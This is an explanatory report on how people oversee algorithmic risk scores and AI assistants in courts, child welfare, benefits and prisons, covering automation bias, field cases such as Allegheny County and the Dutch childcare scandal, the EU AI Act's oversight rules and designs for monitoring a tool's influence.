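The researchers also report that the chart made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's decisions were more accurate. The average gap shrank from one condition to the next, but participants also made more decisions in each successive condition. The last column estimates the average gap for people with no bias who are right 60% of the time.

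| | Decisions per person | Average gap found | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Advice and chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

With eight decisions, a participant judges only four candidates from each group, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. Large gaps between the groups are therefore common even without prejudice, and they shrink as the number of decisions grows. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions. But chance alone would produce a decline about as large as the one they found, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart reduced bias. Giving participants the same number of decisions in each condition would be a fairer test.

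### An assistant that cites its evidence

In most of these experiments, nobody could tell whether a participant who rejected the advice had corrected an error. In a study of debt cases, the researchers could tell because they had worked out the right answers beforehand.

A court can issue a default judgment when the person sued never responds. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check each request from a company that has bought old debts. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 requests that the court had granted. They found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% contained errors the company should have corrected first.

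The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a language model now well behind the best ones. The assistant checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time, and recommends an answer to each, with quotations from the file that the user can open and check. 66 law students reviewed cases, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

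Each group completed 204 reviews. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| What was wrong with the case | Reviews of such cases | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court should refuse judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| The court should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| The company should correct its papers | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Students with the assistant still let through two of the 11 cases that the court should have refused. They missed three of the six cases in which the company hadn't proved that it owned the debt, as many as students working alone. They caught 12 of 19 defects in proof of the debtor's address, one fewer than students working alone. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant made any particular kind of mistake more or less likely.

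Much of the improvement came from fewer false objections. Among cases that needed no corrections, the share that students rightly accepted rose from 69% to 82%. That saves the court time, but the immediate benefit goes to the companies that sue. The clearest benefit for debtors was in catching inflated claims.

Students rejected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. As automation bias would predict, they also accepted some wrong recommendations where unassisted students had answered correctly, but only in a few cases for each requirement. For the date of the last payment, the assistant was right 87% of the time and the students using it 88%. To do even slightly better than the assistant, they had to reject its wrong answers at nearly seven times the rate they rejected its right ones. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the result is more encouraging than Green and Chen's,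 in which people with a score did worse than the score alone.

The task probably helped, because a student can check the quoted page for the date, whereas a defendant's file can't show whether he will come to court. Worledge and colleagues also replaced debtors' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy hardly changed. They tested only the assistant this way, so the students could still have used its advice differently depending on a debtor's apparent race or gender.

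### Why courts may differ from experiments

The participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that online workers are not experts and usually make predictions rather than decisions. Green and Chen paid participants at most eight cents for an accurate prediction. A judge who takes a defendant's liberty seriously may check a score more carefully than these participants did. However, judges may also follow harsh advice for fear of press criticism, which anonymous participants don't face.

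Repeated use could also change the results. The Dutch participants made one decision, while a bail judge may see hundreds of scores a year. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect people to defer more as they gain experience with reliable tools, as pilots have with cockpit automation. In Kentucky and Virginia, however, the influence of recommendations faded over time. A short experiment can't show whether deference will grow or fade in a particular court.

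Experiments often give people better conditions for judging than courts do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants usually see only a few relevant facts, while judges must also deal with police reports, victims' statements and everything else in the file. In one well-known experiment, lay people learned immediately whether each prediction was right, which bail judges learn much later, if at all. Those lay people did much better than participants in later studies without that feedback.

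The students in the debt study also differed from court staff in training and workload. They had 80 minutes of instruction, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff have more experience but only four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough to require refusal, so even the unassisted students were stricter than the court. With less time, staff might gain more from an assistant that finds the right page, or they might accept its answers without opening the page. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could show which happens with a steady flow of real cases.

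## Officials who followed faulty tools and officials who caught the faults

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk tool in August 2016, and a software fault made some of its scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how workers responded to right and wrong scores, and found that workers followed the wrong ones less often. Researchers could not ethically have set up this test themselves, because they would have had to give workers false scores for real children.

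### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to screen the call in, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. For each child, the tool estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. The worker sees only the highest score in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child has a removal score of 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" screen-in, but the worker can still reject it if a supervisor agrees.

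The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool with facts. Some wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family with earlier child-welfare cases as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't explain who discovered this or how. They suggest workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. So workers seem to have corrected individual scores without realising the software was broken.

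The researchers worked out the correct scores by recalculating the inputs from the county's records and running the same model on them. Most of the scores workers had seen were right or nearly right. But some calls with the same displayed score had different correct scores, so the researchers could test whether workers could tell those calls apart.

| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
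| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All calls with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Calls with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low, and the home visits support their judgement. Among visited families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what home visits would have revealed about the families that workers screened out.

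Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, not much more than the 34% of mandatory labels they rejected overall. This may be because a worker who reads the file can see an earlier case that the score missed, but nothing in the file stands out when a score is too high. Rejecting a correct label was not always an error, because workers had to consider more than risk.

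The tool did affect workers' decisions. Among calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, while the rate for all calls stayed at around 45%. This comparison matters because workers who ignored the tool and relied on the file would also have followed wrong scores less often.

Among the calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these calls, it is unclear why the screen-in rate rose after the tool was introduced. The tool may have prompted workers to read the records more carefully, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

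The recalculated scores are also flawed, because they could include facts that nobody knew at the time of the call. Records change as a case develops, for example when officials identify a different person as the abuser. If some of those facts came from investigations, the workers who ordered the investigations would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to matter less than the false zeros.

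The study found no clear sign of selective adherence. After the tool arrived, screen-in rates for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The rates did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

Workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. They also had experience making these decisions without a score.

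### Dutch officials who weren't told why

Officials at the Dutch tax authority had much less to help them judge whether a risk score was right. The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for low-income families, and calculates the final amount later. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to decide which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing on reports by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and a parliamentary committee.

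The tax authority built the model from past applications that it had classified as correct or incorrect. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors, so an application that resembled earlier incorrect ones got a higher score. Not being a Dutch citizen also raised the score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the parents with the highest scores and sent their applications to an official for review.

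The official received no information about why the score was high. Parents had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the money, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, the tax authority often didn't answer. An official could label a parent a fraudster over a minor error, and a missing signature was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to uphold even false accusations.

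The Data Protection Authority's report of July 2020 found that the model used citizenship and gave reviewers no explanations. It also found that officials themselves had searched for fraud by nationality. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice to parents was unprecedented. The tax authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and by June 2021 about 42,000 had come forward as victims.

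Amnesty International does not blame the model for all of the harm. Harsh repayment rules would have ruined some families no matter how officials had selected them. We also cannot tell how often reviewers deferred to the model without knowing how many high-scoring applications they cleared. But officials who were already searching by nationality were unlikely to object to a model that used it in its scores.

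Even a fair and careful reviewer would have struggled to notice the discrimination. Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and 10% of each group forget a signature. The model selects 100 citizens and 500 non-citizens for review, and the reviewers find 10 missing signatures among the citizens and 50 among the non-citizens. Every finding is accurate, but five times as many non-citizens lose their benefits. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect this pattern, whereas a hotline worker in Allegheny County could find a missing fact by opening a single file.

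### When staff keep almost every rating

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks, including the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. For a full assessment, they answer 43 questions about the prisoner, and the software rates each risk as low, medium or high. A colleague called a validator then confirms or changes the result, which helps inform decisions about leave and parole.

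Validators rarely change the software's rating. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, who ran the prison service's rehabilitation programmes, says that their decision matches the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021) reports in *RisCanvi*, an article in the newspaper El País, that Camps estimates staff change only 1% of ratings. Neither article gives the data behind Camps's estimates.

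Spanish police usually keep the automatic ratings of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the rating in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* cites the same percentage and concludes that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm.

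That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the 95%. AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise VioGén's rating but doesn't mention lowering it. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a rating is too high still counts as agreeing. Most ratings are also low. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that VioGén classified about 85% of women with active cases as facing little risk. An officer who considered most cases low-risk would agree with most of these ratings without looking at them.

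In Catalonia, the rating the validator sees already partly reflects the staff's own opinion, because some of the 43 questions they answer require judgement, such as how impulsive a prisoner is. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who receive the 43 answers predict reoffending about as well as the software. They might therefore reach many of the same ratings independently, although equally accurate forecasters can still disagree about individuals. Singh and Castillo (2026) compared alternative formulas for RisCanvi in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* and found that the formulas disagreed about individual prisoners much less than they could have in theory.

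There is also some evidence that staff defer to RisCanvi. Castillo Ocaranza describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If staff would be stricter on their own but keep at least 95% of its ratings, the tool has probably changed some of their decisions.

Lack of time may contribute. In *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023), ten current or recent members of prison teams described their work with RisCanvi. Staff must complete an assessment before a prisoner can get leave or parole, and all ten complained that they had too little time to do it properly. Some admitted to rushing, and one said that people automate the process to survive. Similarly, police officers raised VioGén's ratings less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary of Eticas's findings in the AI Incident Database.

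A high agreement rate limits how many errors people could have corrected, though it can't prove that they deferred to the tool. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, followed prisoners released in 2015. The full assessment had rated 10% of those who did not reoffend violently as high risk, and 72% of those who did as low or medium risk. If all of these count as errors, at least 10% of the ratings were wrong, whatever share of the prisoners reoffended. If validators changed no more than 5% of the ratings, they left at least half of the errors in place. This doesn't mean that they were careless, because they may have had no evidence at the time that a rating was wrong.

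### A low rating and two murders

AlgorithmWatch describes a case from February 2018 in which a woman in Castellón told the police that her husband had threatened her. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, and the police reported a low risk. She asked a judge to bar her husband from seeing their two young daughters, but the judge refused, partly because of the low rating. Seven months later, her husband killed both girls.

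The low rating therefore affected the judge as well as the police. The judge could grant or reject the request whatever the police thought, but received the rating as a police assessment. Critics also complained that VioGén overlooked the danger to children, and a new version in March 2019 began to identify cases in which children were at risk.

Cases like this can show how a check fails, but not how often. A leaked document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a low or "non-specific" rating. If about 85% of all women assessed had such a rating then, as they did ten years later, we would expect about 13 of the 15 to have one even if the ratings had nothing to do with who was killed. The figure doesn't show that VioGén worked well, but it also can't establish how often the police missed a threat they could have recognised.

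For that, researchers would need to examine a sample drawn from all cases, including those in which officers raised the rating and those in which nothing happened. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

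### Court orders that staff drafted with AI

Some judges now receive finished text from AI systems, which leaves them even less to do than a risk score does. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley told the US Senate about two federal judges whose staff had used AI to draft court orders. The orders were inaccurate, but the judges approved them, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

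Both judges had complete authority over the text, and their approval was supposed to be the check. A judge who receives a risk score still has to make a decision and explain it, but a draft order already contains both, so the judge can finish the case by signing it.

A language model can also invent a precedent that looks like a real one. A judge who reads the draft for its reasoning may find nothing wrong, because the only way to catch the error is to look up the case. If an order has 30 citations and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. The judge may assume that a clerk has already done this, much as the pretrial officer in Virginia counted on the judge to correct an overcautious recommendation.

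New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey has introduced a bill, S.10741, that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority. Despite the newspaper's headline, the bill would not ban AI from court opinions or treat its use as misconduct in itself. It exempts good-faith interpretations of the law and minor errors that a judge can quickly correct. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider whether the errors affected the outcome, how many there were, and what training or checking procedures the judge had.

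This would be much easier to enforce than a rule about how heavily a judge may rely on a risk score, because anyone can look up a citation and the losing side has good reason to. But the bill doesn't appear to cover errors that are harder to find, such as a real precedent that doesn't support the draft's argument or a summary that omits half the evidence. These could harm the losing side as much as an invented case.

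Federal rules may take longer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary is close to shelving its own AI project, partly because officials can't agree on how to define AI. The orders that Grassley described became known because someone noticed the errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often judges approve AI drafts without checking them. The closest experimental evidence is the study of default judgments, in which law students rejected most of an assistant's wrong recommendations when they could open the quoted pages.

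### Why the hotline's check worked better

| | Allegheny hotline | Dutch tax authority | Catalan prisons | US federal court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | The call and correct county records | The application and whatever parents sent | Interviews and prison files | The case file and published law |
| Time to check | Enough to read the records | Unknown | Too little, according to staff | Unknown |
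| Reasons for the output | Hidden | Hidden | Staff know the 43 answers | In the draft, but possibly wrong |
| Cost of disagreeing | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Less money recovered | Possible blame if a prisoner reoffends | Research and rewriting |
| Output | A number, sometimes with a label | A score that triggered a review | Low, medium or high | Finished text |

Allegheny's workers noticed many of the errors without getting explanations of the scores, although the Dutch scandal seems to show that tools should provide them. The workers had a correct record that didn't depend on the tool, and enough time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that a list of the facts behind the score might have made some workers less careful. If the list had contained the same false zeros, a worker who trusted it would have had less reason to open the original records.

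AI-written court drafts come with reasons, but the same system wrote the reasons and the conclusion, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. To check the draft, a judge has to compare it with something the system didn't write, such as the precedent itself or the case documents.

The obstacles to disagreeing with a tool seem to matter too, although their effect can't be separated from the other differences between these cases. Allegheny's workers rejected a third of mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, which suggests that a modest procedural hurdle need not stop people from using their judgement. The Dutch authority's need to recover money was a stronger deterrent, because clearing an innocent family made its fraud detection look less worthwhile.

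Experience may be harder to preserve than access to records. Allegheny's workers had learned to assess calls before they had the tool, so they knew what to look for when a score seemed wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

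## What oversight rules can require

A law can require organisations to provide the conditions that helped Allegheny's hotline workers catch errors. The main existing rule, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, deals mostly with how a system is built and what the people overseeing it understand. From 2 December 2027, it will apply to high-risk uses such as courts' risk scores.

### A duty to make people aware

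The current text of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, to interpret, reject or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

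The Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For a risk score, the provider might be a software company and the deployer a court. The provider builds some safeguards into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

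Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division doesn't match the causes of the problem. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the deployer controls how many cases each person handles, how tired they are and whether anyone holds them to account, all of which may affect how far they defer to the system. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should cover it too. This reading is plausible, but courts don't have to accept it.

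Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think they can meet the duty just by warning users about automation bias. A judge could read the warning in the manual, remember it and still have only five minutes for each hearing. They reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its warning works hasn't met the duty.

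Enforcing that view would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely shows whether automation bias influenced it. Re-running a court's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings staff received and the time stamps on their decisions. They add that only another legal procedure can establish whether a judicial decision was correct. This is a serious obstacle for sentencing but a smaller one for bail, where a court can at least count missed hearings among the people it released.

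A duty aimed only at preventing deference could also lead people to trust the system too little. A provider worried about fines might fill the screen with doubts about its own output, and staff might then reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate people's mistakes more readily than a transfer of power to machines. That choice harms a person who stays in jail because a judge wrongly rejected a release recommendation.

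Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not selective adherence, where judges follow a tool's advice for some groups and not others. Its general aim of protecting fundamental rights covers discrimination, so a regulator could still object if judges followed release advice mainly for white defendants. But the list of things overseers must understand doesn't require providers to warn them about selective adherence, and judges who adhere selectively do so by using their power to override the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people use AI, including other biases, which would at least let the rule change as the evidence does.

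### What compliance might look like in Spain

A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a practical test as its main measure against automation bias. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice. In one example, a system proposes a grant that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right amount. The guide restricts this mode to test environments because a planted error in a live case could harm someone.

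Testing officials with planted errors is much better than a paragraph in a manual, since it measures what people do. But a test that counts only the errors they catch would reward someone who rejects everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official reviews 100 test cases, ten of them with planted errors. She catches nine of the ten but also rejects 30 of the 90 correct outputs. She has made 31 mistakes, compared with ten if she had accepted every output. The deployer therefore needs to count wrongly rejected outputs as well. It could also test for selective adherence by showing different officials the same file under different names.

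AESIA recommends training that ends with an assessment, and a log of both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. People may be more careful in training than on a busy workday, so passing the assessment doesn't guarantee good oversight at work. A deployer could use the log to calculate how often people agreed with the system, but not how much it influenced their decisions.

The European Union has meanwhile relaxed a related duty. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation that made this change also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could include tests like Spain's.

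### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks better training and testing wouldn't solve the main problem. An oversight rule lets an agency adopt a tool it doesn't trust because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. If the person can't, the rule has made the tool easier to adopt without making it safer. Green thinks an agency should improve a tool or stop using it if it expects staff to override the tool constantly.

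The promise of human oversight also shifts blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the software blamed the people who had used it. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the software. Green describes a similar case in Austria, where the employment service praised its algorithm as precise and objective, then told critics it was just a second opinion.

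Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. The agency would first ask whether the use is so objectionable that no accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. If not, the tool's role would depend on how far people can trust it and how much the decision requires individual judgement.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit | Only people |
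| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, with the tool where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and a tool to work together must then show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination first on lay people, who are cheap to recruit, then on the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring its use after adoption. The agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council reviews each department's report at a public meeting.

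This would move responsibility to the people who choose the tool, and it would require evidence that oversight works instead of assuming that it does. Dane County's first-year results would not meet that requirement, because the printout did not detectably reduce the judge's errors.

Under Green's proposal, judges decide without the tool while the evidence is missing, but their unaided decisions may be harmful too. The studies in Viljoen's review weakly suggest that custody fell after courts adopted tools, so a county that waited for proof might have kept more people in jail. Green replies that an agency that rejects a tool can still pursue other reforms. That answer is stronger where the agency has another reform ready.

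### A reviewer reassures people even when the review is minimal

Recent experiments support Green's fear of false reassurance. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants how fair they found decisions about bail, sentences and arbitration. In some cases a person had decided alone, in some an algorithm had, and in others a person had checked what the algorithm recommended. People generally see an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer gave the case only minimal scrutiny.

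The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

The experiments measured whether decisions seemed fair, not whether a brief review catches errors. They show that an agency can't use public confidence as evidence that its oversight works, since a court that gave judges 30 seconds per case might reassure the public about as well as one that gave them 30 minutes.

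Despite this criticism, a judge who rarely improves on the tool may still be worth having, because a judge's authority has uses besides catching the tool's mistakes. The judge can give reasons that a higher court can review, and a named person is responsible for the result. Someone also has to be able to act on a fact that no designer expected, such as that a defendant missed a hearing because he was giving evidence in another courtroom. Green accepts much of this and doesn't propose letting algorithms decide alone.

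But each of these protections depends on the conditions in which the judge works. An appeal does little good if the record does not show how the score affected the decision. It is unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for an error if, like the officials in the Dutch benefits scandal, she had no means of noticing it. An unusual fact helps only if somebody has time to hear it. These protections justify keeping a person in charge, so the rules should help that person do the job well.

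### Deciding before seeing the advice

A court could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score, so that they weigh the file first and the score can't become their starting point. Green cites experiments in which this step improved the way people worked with algorithms. But judges would probably stick to their first answer, as participants in Grgić-Hlača's study usually did. This would protect their decisions from the tool's errors, but the score would rarely lead them to correct their own.

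The provisional decisions would also show roughly what the judge would have done without the score, though a judge may not think hard about a decision that doesn't count. They would keep judges in practice too, which might partly address De-Arteaga's worry about staff who have never worked without a tool.

Another option is to show the score without a recommendation. The judge would see that the defendant has a 4 for missed court dates, but no advice on what to do about it. This should reduce deference, because recommendations influence judges separately from the scores, as Albright found in Kentucky.

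Kentucky's recommendation made judges more lenient, so removing it and showing them only the score could put more people in jail. Judges would also have to decide for themselves what the score means, and Kentucky's judges seem to have read "moderate" differently for Black and white defendants. A court could keep recommendations to release and drop recommendations to detain. This would favour release by design, so the legislature or the court's leaders should make that choice, and make it openly.

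### Reasons for agreeing, and a review of overrides

Rules often require a written reason only when a judge overrides the risk score, which makes agreeing with it easier. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove that advantage. It might also make a judge notice when she can't name anything in the file that supports the score.

There is little evidence that requiring judges to give written reasons works. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, and there is even less evidence for requiring reasons when a judge agrees with the score. Kentucky's judges could meet their state's requirement with "flight risk", and a judge who agrees with a score could just as easily write "criminal history" every time. A better form might require the judge to name one fact that the tool doesn't count and say where it appears in the file,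 or to state that they found none. An inspector could check a sample of these forms against the files.

Giving reasons could also make a poor decision more convincing. A 2026 paper by Henning and Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, is about how providing reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. If stock phrases have this effect too, the requirement to give reasons could reassure defendants without improving the decisions.

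None of this would reveal selective adherence, which appears only across many cases. To detect it, a court has to compare overrides by group, as Green recommends for race. It should separate harsh overrides from lenient ones and compare people with the same recommendation and similar charges. A comparison by group revealed the racial gap in violent felony cases in New York.

A gap like this can show a court where to investigate, but not whether the tool caused it. It also creates an incentive to close the gap, even in ways that help nobody. For example, judges in New York could close theirs by following fewer release recommendations for white defendants. And if the tool rates one group too harshly, equal override rates would not correct that.

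### Feedback to judges and time for each case

Individual feedback could help judges learn which of their overrides work. A private report could show a judge how many of the people she released against the tool's advice came back to court and how many didn't. Immediate feedback may explain why lay people predicted so well in one of the earlier experiments.

Bail is harder because of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for the defendants a judge releases. A report that left out detained defendants would mostly count mistaken releases, and a judge could improve her figures by releasing fewer people. She might also react to chance changes in her figures. A useful report would cover several years, show successful releases alongside failures, and estimate how detained defendants would have done if released, where the court's system of assigning cases allows it.

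Workload limits address the cause that a deployer controls most directly. A judge with more time can open the file. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload among the factors that research links to automation bias, and Esthappan's interviews with judges and the findings about overworked Spanish police also suggest that workload matters. But no experiment described so far has tested whether judges given more time make fewer errors than their colleagues.

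More time could even make some decisions worse. The weaker judges in Angelova's study misused facts such as an out-of-state address, and more time with the file might give them more such facts to misuse. Unless a court hires more judges, longer hearings also mean that people wait longer for a bail decision, and they may be in jail while they wait.

### When less deference makes decisions less equal

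Most of these measures encourage people to rely less on the tool. If their reliance falls more for one group than for another, a measure meant to reduce automation bias will worsen selective adherence. In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends release for 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and the court then warns its judges not to trust the tool too much.

| Release recommendations that judges follow | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Gap |
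|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 93% | 94% | 2 points |
| After the warning | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |

Judges had started to think for themselves, but mostly about group B. An inspector who looked only at the agreement rate would see it fall from 94% to 80% and could miss that difference. A general warning doesn't specify when judges should doubt the tool, so they may doubt it most when it contradicts what they already believe about a defendant.

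This is a risk, but nobody has shown that warnings usually have this effect. The parole experiment that used a chart of the AI system's supposed bias was too small to show whether they do. Encouraging people to follow a tool can also do harm. In Virginia, racial disparities grew in the courts where the low-risk label had the largest effect on sentences. A regulator therefore can't prevent selective adherence just by asking for more or less agreement with a tool. Any measure that changes how often people follow a tool needs a check on whose cases changed.

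### A monitoring example

A court can measure how much a risk score influences its judges by withholding the score in some cases. Suppose a court holds 20,000 bail hearings a year. Staff calculate a score for every case, but a computer randomly picks 2,000 hearings in which the judge doesn't see it. Judges release 70% of defendants in those hearings and 73% in the other 18,000.

The difference is 3 percentage points. Chance could have produced some of it, so the court calculates a 95% margin from the two release rates and the two numbers of hearings:

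1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 2,000 + 0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 18,000) ≈ 0.021

The margin of error is about 2.1 points, which puts the effect between roughly 0.9 and 5.1 points. Because the computer chose the cases, the court can be fairly confident that showing the score caused more releases. The best estimate is about 540 extra releases a year among the 18,000, but the data are consistent with anything from 160 to 920.

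This is a net figure, so the tool may have changed more decisions than that. As in Dane County, the comparison could also understate the tool's influence if judges learn how it tends to score cases and apply the same patterns when they can't see the score.

Nor does the release rate show whether the decisions improved. Here are two possibilities with the same 3-point difference.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Without the score | With the score, possibility 1 | With the score, possibility 2 |
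|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 730 | 730 |
| Released, then missed court or had a new arrest | 105 | 105 | 135 |
| Released, no misconduct | 595 | 625 | 595 |
| Change in errors | | 30 fewer | 30 more |

The tool frees 30 people in both possibilities, but they behave well only in the first. The court can tell the two apart by following up the released defendants, and the Dane County calculation lets it measure the change in errors without knowing what the detained defendants would have done if released.

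After one year, even the extreme results in the table would not quite rule out chance. With these numbers, the margin on the change in errors would be a little over 3 points, or just over 30 errors per 1,000 hearings. Three years of data would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points. Withholding the score in half of the hearings would reduce it to about 1.9 points in a single year, but far more decisions would then be made without the tool.

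Checking for selective adherence also takes more data. If the court splits its defendants into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the tool's effects on them is about 4.2 points. A year of this monitoring could therefore miss a tool that raised releases by 5 points in one group and 1 point in the other, which is a large difference in practice.

If the errors fall, the court will know that judges do better with the tool than without it. But it won't know whether judges are good at spotting the tool's mistakes, because they might have done even better by following every recommendation.

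### Independence, privacy and cost

Judges may object that monitoring threatens their independence. In an article on AI in judicial decisions, Winter treats judicial independence as one of three pillars of liberal democracy that such systems challenge, along with equal treatment and transparency. The objection is strongest when someone outside the judiciary can use a judge's figures to reward or punish her. Using her rate of agreement with the tool this way would be especially dangerous, because a target for that rate would amount to an order to follow the tool.

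The random test measures a tool's effect across the whole court, so nobody has to evaluate individual judges. Senior judges could run it, publish the court's results and send each judge's own figures only to her. The drawback is that the public wouldn't learn which judges do badly. But publishing each judge's record could change decisions for the wrong reasons, as approaching elections seem to have done in Angelova's research.

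Some defendants may object that the test treats them unequally, because chance decides whether the judge sees their score. That objection would be strong if the court already knew that the score helped, or whom it helped. Until then, nobody can say which defendants are worse off. The court can set a date for reviewing the results and a rule for stopping the test early.

Privacy is a harder problem for the group comparisons, which require data such as people's ethnicity. The European Union's July regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and when other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, restrict access and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. They also can't pass it to anyone else, which could make it difficult for independent researchers to check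 a court's work.

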